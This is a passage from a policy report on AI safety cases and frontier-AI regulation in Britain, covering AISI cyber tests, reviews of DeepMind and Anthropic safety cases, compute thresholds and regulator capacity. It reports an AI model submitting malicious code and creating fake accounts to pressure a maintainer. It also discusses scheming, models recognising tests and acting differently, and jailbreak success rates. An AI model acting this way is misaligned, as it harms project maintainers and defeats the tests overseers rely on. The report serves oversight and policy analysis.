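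AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took five hours and 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

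The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. So the result does not show that either model could break into any company it chose. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that its model could not, and these results make that very hard. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

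Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make in biology. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still argues, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Evaluators are also running out of tests that models fail. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, so the conclusion was more an informed judgement than a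 test result.

### Safeguards and good behaviour

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get round its rules on hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent still got through. If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who made five attempts would have a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky, so the true chance should be lower. A safety case would need evidence on how all the layers work together, and the refusal rate covers only one.

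Developers often get this evidence by asking a red team, people who play the attacker, to break the safeguards. If the team fails, that may be because the safeguards are strong or because the team is weak. AISI therefore argued in 2024 that a safety case must also show that the red team was skilled and had strong incentives to succeed.

The trustworthiness argument is that the model will not cause harm of its own accord. It would be the most valuable argument for a very capable model, because it would still hold where the safeguards had gaps, but events in 2026 have weakened it. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also stressed that the model had not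 escaped its test environment, because AISI had allowed internet access, and that the developer's hacking safeguards were off. These conditions matter less for a trustworthiness argument than for a control argument, since a trustworthy model should behave well without safeguards. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cyber security tests.

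### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

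The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. It divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim, and aim to leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. The team read the case separately before discussing it, so that they would not all settle on the same objections. They then built their own model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias.

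DeepMind's argument has two main premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (roughly, knowing enough about its own circumstances) and the stealth of a very skilled human. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do. But they found serious problems before they reached the premises.

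One serious flaw in DeepMind's safety case was that it never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind had described it as harm large enough to significantly affect humanity, and said that society should decide the exact threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, and settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind could not have looked up a definition in a regulator's guidance, as an offshore operator would. That is a good reason for a government to set the objective before it asks anyone to write a case.

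The reviewers also had no system model, meaning a description of exactly what the case covered, so they could not tell whether it was about the model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind said that the case applied to internal deployment, but not whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. HSE would be unlikely to accept an offshore safety case that did not identify the platform. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it mainly as research.

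The first premise turned out to have weak support. To show that a model would need exceptional stealth, DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cited threat modelling and examples as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They offered two counter-examples:

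- On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

Neither the Knight Capital nor the CrowdStrike incident involved stealth. In each, somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. Knight Capital is a weaker example than it looks, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate scheming. But DeepMind formally made the much broader claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, so CrowdStrike is a fair objection to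 the premise as written.

For the second premise, the reviewers graded the evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind's tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The reviewers did not put numbers on these judgments because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been subjective.

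They then wrote three counter-cases. The first was that DeepMind had relied too heavily on tests of behaviour and had not shown that the model was doing its best on them. The second was that it had compared AI with human employees, although AI works much faster and can produce more than people can check. The third was that it had assured only the product. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, companies must also show that their processes and organisation are sound. The third objection best fits the experience of Piper Alpha, where the written permit system was adequate but people did not use it properly.

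The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind said it covered immediate successors within about four months, but named no measurable sign that would show it had expired. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of them, because a model is more useful when it plans better and understands its surroundings better.

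Barrett and colleagues worked only from published documents, and DeepMind may have had better ones. They also judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They regard its faults as typical of the field, which is hard to dispute, since few developers have published anything detailed enough to criticise in this way.

### What safety engineers find missing

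Other safety engineers have raised the same objection about product and process. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the practices that made safety cases work there. They find that most published AI safety cases start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because nobody can find anything wrong with it. These cases give much less attention to the choice of training data and to managers' decisions during development. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published template in which a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack rests directly on test results, without an argument connecting the two.

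Feakins and colleagues discuss a paper that suggests arguments about organisation and training culture are relevant only to less capable systems. They think the opposite may be true, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it. Their argument is more convincing, and British law takes the same view of offshore platforms.

Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, also co-wrote a more ambitious proposal. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "balanced, integrated and grounded" case for the whole system. The case would combine four arguments, covering ethics, the system in its setting, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model underneath. The ethical argument addresses whether the people who bear the risks also share the benefits.

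A safety case is much easier to write when the system has one job. In one example, a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires must place each fire within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours and find 95 per cent of the active fires in the images it takes. It may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers can test each of these requirements against real fires.

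Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm by itself, because harm also needs a setting, such as a person with bad intentions and the means to act on the model's output. This supports the government's preference for regulating AI where people use it. But a publicly available chatbot's setting is the whole of society, and no hospital or fire service can write the safety case for that. The developer would still have to write the part about the general-purpose model, which is the hardest of the four.

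### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that come close to being safety cases, and METR has been reviewing them since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the first report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models causing a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low but not negligible".

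In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR had seen the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work on its own was a small survey of its employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. When METR (2026) reviewed a different report from February, on the risks of AI automating research, it again objected to a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

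METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to use, but a permission regime would need the safety case before release. A regulator could get some of this evidence by allowing a limited release first, as a hold point would, though a few weeks with 40 customers would be much less informative than a few weeks with the public.

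The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims that mix the types of argument. Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

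These phrases convey the uncertainty honestly, but they fall far short of showing a risk as low as one in ten million. Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance that the model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the model is badly misaligned and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. To meet the objective in the sketch, the chance that this combination leads to a catastrophe could be no more than 1 in 80,000. Anthropic gives no measured rates from which to calculate that chance.

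METR had very different levels of access for its two reviews of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of that review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed in November and also drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under a permission regime, such a disagreement could determine whether the company had to stop and seek permission.

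### Models that recognise tests

Most of the evidence in these documents comes from watching how a model behaves in artificial situations. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a pressure vessel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is there. METR disagreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought evaluation awareness could have weakened the company's tests for misalignment.

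The problem seems to be growing. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's own figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether it is treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. This happened in 32 per cent of test transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

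Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe model always passes a particular test, and an unsafe one passes 10 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test 43 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 49 per cent, and a pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 5 per cent. If an unsafe model always recognised the test, a pass would leave that chance at 10 per cent.

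Running more tests helps if the model recognises only some of them as tests, but much less if they all look artificial in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

The figures do not show whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it thinks it is in a test. It might behave worse, for example, because it thinks nothing is at stake. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often recognising a test affects a choice but says little about the direction or size of the effect, so nobody outside the company knows how far to discount its results. AISI had the same difficulty in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), its follow-up to the July incident. Newer Claude models attacked the project less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become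 better behaved or better at spotting tests, and a regulator would want to know which.

Developers can fix some of the weaknesses in testing by making tests more realistic, comparing a model's behaviour when it does and does not recognise a test, and using records from real use. Anthropic also tells its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases will eventually have to rely more on understanding how a model works internally, but developers do not yet understand their models well enough for that.

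### Why defenders still want safety cases

Buhl and colleagues think regulators can start asking for safety cases now, even though reliable methods for very dangerous models do not yet exist. If a developer cannot make a good argument that such a model is safe, it should not deploy it, and the failed attempt would reveal this to the regulator. On this view, these models should not be released until research breakthroughs make good safety cases for them possible. Buhl and colleagues concede that a model could in theory be safe for reasons its developer could not write down, but find it hard to imagine a real example.

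This is the best reply to the objections, and the example of the drilling rig whose owner gave up on its safety case in the 1990s supports it. Barrett and colleagues also found many of the main gaps in DeepMind's case on their first reading. They say that with close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

But the reply depends on reviewers recognising a bad case, which they failed to do with the Nimrod, and on the regulator being willing to refuse. A regulator that applied the one-in-ten-million figure strictly would have to refuse every frontier model, including those already in public use, and ministers would be unlikely to tolerate that for long. If it quietly accepted weak arguments instead, it would give the public the false assurance that critics warn about.

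Buhl and colleagues suggest a more cautious start, requiring developers to submit safety cases but giving the regulator no power to block a release. Both sides would learn what a good case looks like, though a developer could ignore the criticism. A regulator with the power to refuse would do better to set a less exact objective at first and accept cases with a narrow scope. For example, a developer might make a sound case for letting a few vetted companies use a model to find weaknesses in their own software, with staff monitoring the model and able to switch it off. No developer or reviewer has yet shown how to write a sound case for making GPT-6.2 Astra available to anyone with an account.

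## Where to draw the line between frontier and ordinary AI

A chemical company can work out its COMAH tier from the quantities of dangerous substances it holds. The danger of an AI model can't be measured so directly, so a law on frontier AI would have to use a proxy. It could use the computing power used to train the model, the model's size relative to the largest in existence, its abilities in tests, the developer's size or spending, or the developer's decision to publish the weights. None of these is an ideal measure, which would track danger, be hard to avoid easily, and let developers know in advance which side of the line they were on.

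*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also concluded that no single threshold was enough. It added that outsiders should be able to check whatever measure is used. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few did anything visible to comply.

### Training compute

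Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also uses 10²⁶.

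Developers budget the computing for a training run before they start, so they know the amount in advance, and the data centre that hosts the run can confirm it. For several years the amount also gave regulators a fair idea of what a model would be able to do, because performance improved predictably as developers added computing and data (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. It can also classify a model by its abilities, but Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because without it officials would have to choose which of many models to examine.

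Compute is a poor guide to danger. COMAH's lower-tier threshold for petrol is more than 8,000 times its threshold for phosgene, but a single compute threshold treats training on video clips the same as training on virology. Biden's order came closer to COMAH by setting a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even among general-purpose models, more compute does not always mean more ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

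A fixed line also goes out of date as methods improve. If developers needed a quarter as many operations each year to reach the same ability, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations this year would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's line. That rate of improvement is slightly slower than the 400 per cent a year that Ball estimated in 2025.

### Getting under the line

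*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to build a frontier model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model and continue training it, or do more of the computing when the model runs.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a further-trained version of the older one. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, expected it to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to three on its index. A compute rule counts this extra training only if it adds the compute from later rounds to that of the original run. SB 53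 does so, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The EU Act refers to "cumulative" compute, but Caputo thinks the word would have to be read very broadly to cover the methods behind reasoning models.

Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability, but another company did the computing that produced it. American agencies and developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own new architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro a counter-example, because the model improved after American developers had tightened their defences. This is weak evidence, since a company could have collected the answers earlier. If the accusers and the accused cannot settle whether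 distillation happened, a regulator would struggle to add the larger model's computing to the smaller one's total.

More computing at run time can make a model more capable without any extra training. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of finding a usable flaw in a program on each attempt, and the attacker has a copy of the program on which to test each result. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 90 per cent after 22 attempts and 99.5 per cent after 50. A developer's test that allowed only one attempt would give a 10 per cent success rate, although an attacker who made 50 attempts would almost always succeed. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

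### How many models each line would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing the world would use for AI and how developers would divide it between large and small models. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
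| Above 10²⁶, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷, total by end of year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. That is consistent with the median of 45 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These forecasts are harder to check because the list of 33 includes only two models above 10²⁶.

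Outsiders also mostly have to guess how much computing was used to train each model. Epoch AI rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was above the American threshold. A regulator would therefore need the power to see developers' records.

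The forecasts imply about 48 new models above the EU's line in 2028, nearly one a week. The figures are worldwide, and some of the models would never reach Britain. But Kumar and Manning leave out companies that modify other developers' models, and a regulator might want to cover some of those companies.

### Distance from the largest model

A regulator could keep the number of covered models from growing by tying the threshold to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator could cover any model that developers train over the next three months with at least a tenth of the computing used to train the largest one. The median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year.

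According to Ball, concentrating on the frontier makes sense because new abilities usually appear there first, which gives governments a preview of what many more people will soon have. But a line set relative to the largest training run measures novelty more than danger. The largest run on Epoch AI's list of 33 models is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a line at a tenth of the largest run would be 4.6 × 10²⁵. If one company then completed a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the line would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a rival's model at 10²⁶ would fall below it without having become any safer. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

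### Assessed capability

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring danger. For example, a rule could put a model in the upper tier if it could break into a hardened network like the one AISI built for its hardest test. Bommasani and colleagues think such thresholds are promising for safety policy, though they doubt anyone yet knows which tests to trust.

A line based on test results can only be applied late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Such a rule could not make a developer remove dangerous papers from its training data, and it would leave the model unsupervised during training and early testing. Developers could also avoid the line by testing with few attempts or poor tools, and a model might behave differently because it recognised the test. Developers' advertising offers some protection, since a company that promotes a model's programming skills will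 find it hard to argue that the model cannot find flaws in programs.

### Companies and published weights

Ball would regulate companies instead of models, and a company knows its own size in advance. SB 53 combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures such as headcount, because small companies like DeepSeek can build very influential models while a large bank may only be experimenting with AI.

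Spending on AI computing is a better measure of size, but it changes as fast as the models do. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, and the company now spends at about 40 times that threshold. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model. British law already makes the company the dutyholder, so size is more useful for deciding how much paperwork a developer can manage than whether its model is dangerous.

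Publishing weights is the easiest trigger to apply, because the developer decides when to do it and everyone can see when it happens. It shows whether a mistake could be reversed, but not what the model can do. Most open-weight models are harmless, so publication makes sense as a hold point for models already in the upper tier.

The gap between open and closed models affects how much a permission tier can achieve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

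Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and its *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cyber security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards tests they have seen, so the public tests may understate the gap. The six to seven months for cyber security is the most relevant figure for hacking.

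Even a six-month lag between closed and open-weight models is short for a safety regime. If a regulator holds back a closed model because it is good at hacking, an equally capable one may be free to download within a year. A permission tier then only gives defenders time to fix their systems, unless it also covers open-weight developers, most of which are foreign.

### Three invented models

Alder generates video clips. It took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and testers find no dangerous abilities in it. Birch writes software. Its developer, a company with ten employees, downloaded an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 2 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it. Birch finds a usable flaw in well-defended software in about one in ten attempts. Cedar is a general-purpose model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and it finds such flaws in most attempts.

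The compute-only rule puts a model in the upper tier if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Under the capability-only rule, a model is in the upper tier if it can find a usable flaw within 50 attempts. The two-step rule requires a developer to notify the regulator before training if the total operations, including those used to train any model it starts from, will pass 10²⁵. The model's tier then depends on the 50-attempt test.

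| Model | Compute-only rule | Capability-only rule | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Upper tier | Lower tier, known after training | Notifies, then lower tier |
| Birch | Lower tier | Upper tier, known after training | Notifies, then upper tier |
| Cedar | Upper tier | Upper tier, known after training | Notifies, then upper tier |

The compute-only rule gets two of the three wrong, requiring a full safety case for Alder and exempting Birch. The capability-only rule classifies all three correctly, but the regulator learns nothing until training is over, and someone has to test every model on the market to find the dangerous ones. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10²³ operations in May 2025, about ten times as many as above 10²⁵.

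The two-step rule works best, but only because it counts the 5 × 10²⁵ operations that went into Birch's starting model. A dentist's supplier that spent an afternoon adjusting the same model would then also have to notify. Parliament could exempt anyone who adds less than 10²⁴ operations, but some developers would stop just short of that to avoid notifying. The rule would also miss Birch if its developer had trained it from scratch on a larger model's answers, using 6 × 10²⁴ operations in all. The regulator would therefore need the power to put any model in the upper tier because of what it can do, however much computing went into it. The European Commission has a similar power, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the computing threshold.

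Notification also has to come before training, because a rule that begins at release would miss accidents in the laboratory. 虎嗅网's article argues that the EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development and not yet on the market. The models that hacked Hugging Face may have been at that stage. Ansari cites a scholar who thinks the Act does cover systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. A British law could avoid this dispute by requiring notification when a training run is planned.

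Contained-use law also assigns a class in two steps, starting with a provisional one that depends partly on the parent organism. Birch would likewise start in the class of its base model. Biologists settle the final class before the work begins, but an AI developer can't do so until the model is finished. The developer's previous model could determine the provisional class, and if the tests left any doubt, the stricter class would apply, as it does for laboratories.

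It would be less wise to let AI developers grade their own models the way laboratories grade their own work. Scientists risk catching a virus they underrate, but a developer avoids months of delay by underrating a model. The regulator should confirm the tier of every model above the compute line and let developers grade only those below it.

### What the lower tier would owe

Alder's developer would not have to wait for permission. Like a lower-tier chemical site, it would have to notify the regulator, keep a short policy on how it prevents serious accidents, and accept inspections. It would also have to keep its test results, report serious incidents and near misses, let the regulator test the model on request, and give notice before making a material change or releasing the model's weights. Companies below the notification line would have only the general duties.

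The EU's rules for general-purpose models impose duties on providers without requiring prior approval. Providers must, for example, keep technical documents and have a copyright policy. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order corrections (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Later in August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 providers.

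Incident reporting deserves the most attention. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. A lower tier that only required developers to telephone the regulator would still be an improvement.

### Moving between tiers

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to tools that let it act for longer. COMAH allows two years for a safety report after a reclassification, which would be far too long for an AI model. A few weeks would be more suitable, with the developer restricting the newly discovered ability in the meantime. If the developer has already published the weights, moving the model up a tier will not recall copies that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to give testers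 many attempts and ample tools before publication.

How a model moves from frontier to ordinary should depend on which part of the rule is out of date. The compute line only decides who has to notify, so the regulator could raise it each year if most of the models above it turned out to be harmless. The capability line is harder to move. Once an open-weight model can do everything Cedar can, Cedar's developer will argue that supervising Cedar no longer keeps its capabilities from criminals. Ball made a related argument in 2025, that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the risk they added, though he said this could change.

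The developer would have a point about misuse, but a weaker one about Cedar acting on its own inside the company, because an open-weight rival does not reduce that danger. Britain grades natural pathogens partly by whether an effective vaccine or treatment exists, and does not lower a pathogen's grade because more laboratories have it. On the same principle, the regulator could relax its controls on Cedar's hacking once software companies had used such models to find and fix the flaws Cedar can exploit, but keep its controls on the company's internal use of the model.

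## Whether a regulator could assess frontier models well and in time

Wherever Parliament set the threshold, a regulator would have to examine each model above it before the developer could proceed. A British permission regime for high-rise buildings began checking designs in 2023 without enough staff, and within two years developers were typically waiting ten months for decisions that were due by law in three.

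### How HSE assesses an offshore case

HSE divides the work on each offshore safety case among several people. Its *Framework diagram safety case assessment* (2021) describes a manager for each technical topic, an assessment manager who turns the specialists' findings into a recommendation, a case manager who runs the process, and a decision maker who accepts or refuses the case. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists separate guides for assessors on individual topics, including diving and electrical control systems.

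HSE's *Delegated Authority* (2018) allows only permanent operations managers and permanent members of the inspection management team to sign an acceptance. Someone standing in for them can approve a specialist's report but not the whole case. HSE also reserves COMAH decisions for its more senior grades. These restrictions protect quality, but relying on a few managers can create a bottleneck.

HSE allows itself six months to assess a safety case, according to Salus Technical's *Safety Case Assessment for a North Sea operator* (2020), a consultancy's account of helping a company that had submitted two cases at once. Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, sets a six-month limit in its *Safety Case Assessment Procedure* (2023), not counting time spent waiting for more information. It first takes up to two weeks to check that the submission is complete.

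Six months is a small part of an oil platform's life, but AI can change a lot in that time. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. At that pace of doubling, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7 during a 12-week review and 3.2 during a six-month one.

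The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous the model is. A developer will probably have finished a successor by the time a regulator decides whether to permit a model, although the model under review does not improve while the developer waits. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a six-month review that began when the first was introduced would still have been running when the third appeared.

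### How many assessors an AI regulator would need

The number of assessors depends on three quantities:

assessors = cases a year × person-months per case ÷ months of casework each assessor does in a year

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months but covered only scheming. DeepMind's framework tests for risks from misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Reviewing all three might take 12 person-months. Examining how the company manages safety and repeating some of its tests could double that to 24. Each assessor might do ten months of casework a year, after leave and training.

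The regulator's caseload depends on which models the law covers and how many times each must be assessed. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Assessing each once would mean about 15 cases a year, while hold points before internal deployment, limited release and general release would mean about 45. If the law instead covered all the models expected to pass the EU's compute threshold in 2028, about 48, the same three hold points would mean about 144 cases.

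| Cases a year | 4 person-months each | 12 person-months each | 24 person-months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 assessors | 18 | 36 |
| 45 | 18 | 54 | 108 |
| 144 | 58 | 173 | 346 |

The middle figure of 54 is probably the most useful for planning, but it could be too high or too low. Assessors could reuse much of their work from one hold point at the next and use AI to read documents faster, which would lower the figure, though a regulator would need to be careful about relying on a developer's model to review that developer's safety case. But the figure leaves out managers, lawyers, inspectors who visit the company and the people who build tests such as AISI's cyber ranges.

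Adding assessors does not always speed up decisions, because most of the wait in a real system comes from queues and unanswered questions. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case part-time over three months could have put in the same hours in under three weeks full-time. The average number of cases a regulator has open is the number it receives each year multiplied by the time each takes, in years. With 45 cases a year, it would have about ten open at once if each took 12 weeks, and 37 if each took 43 weeks.

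### The Building Safety Regulator

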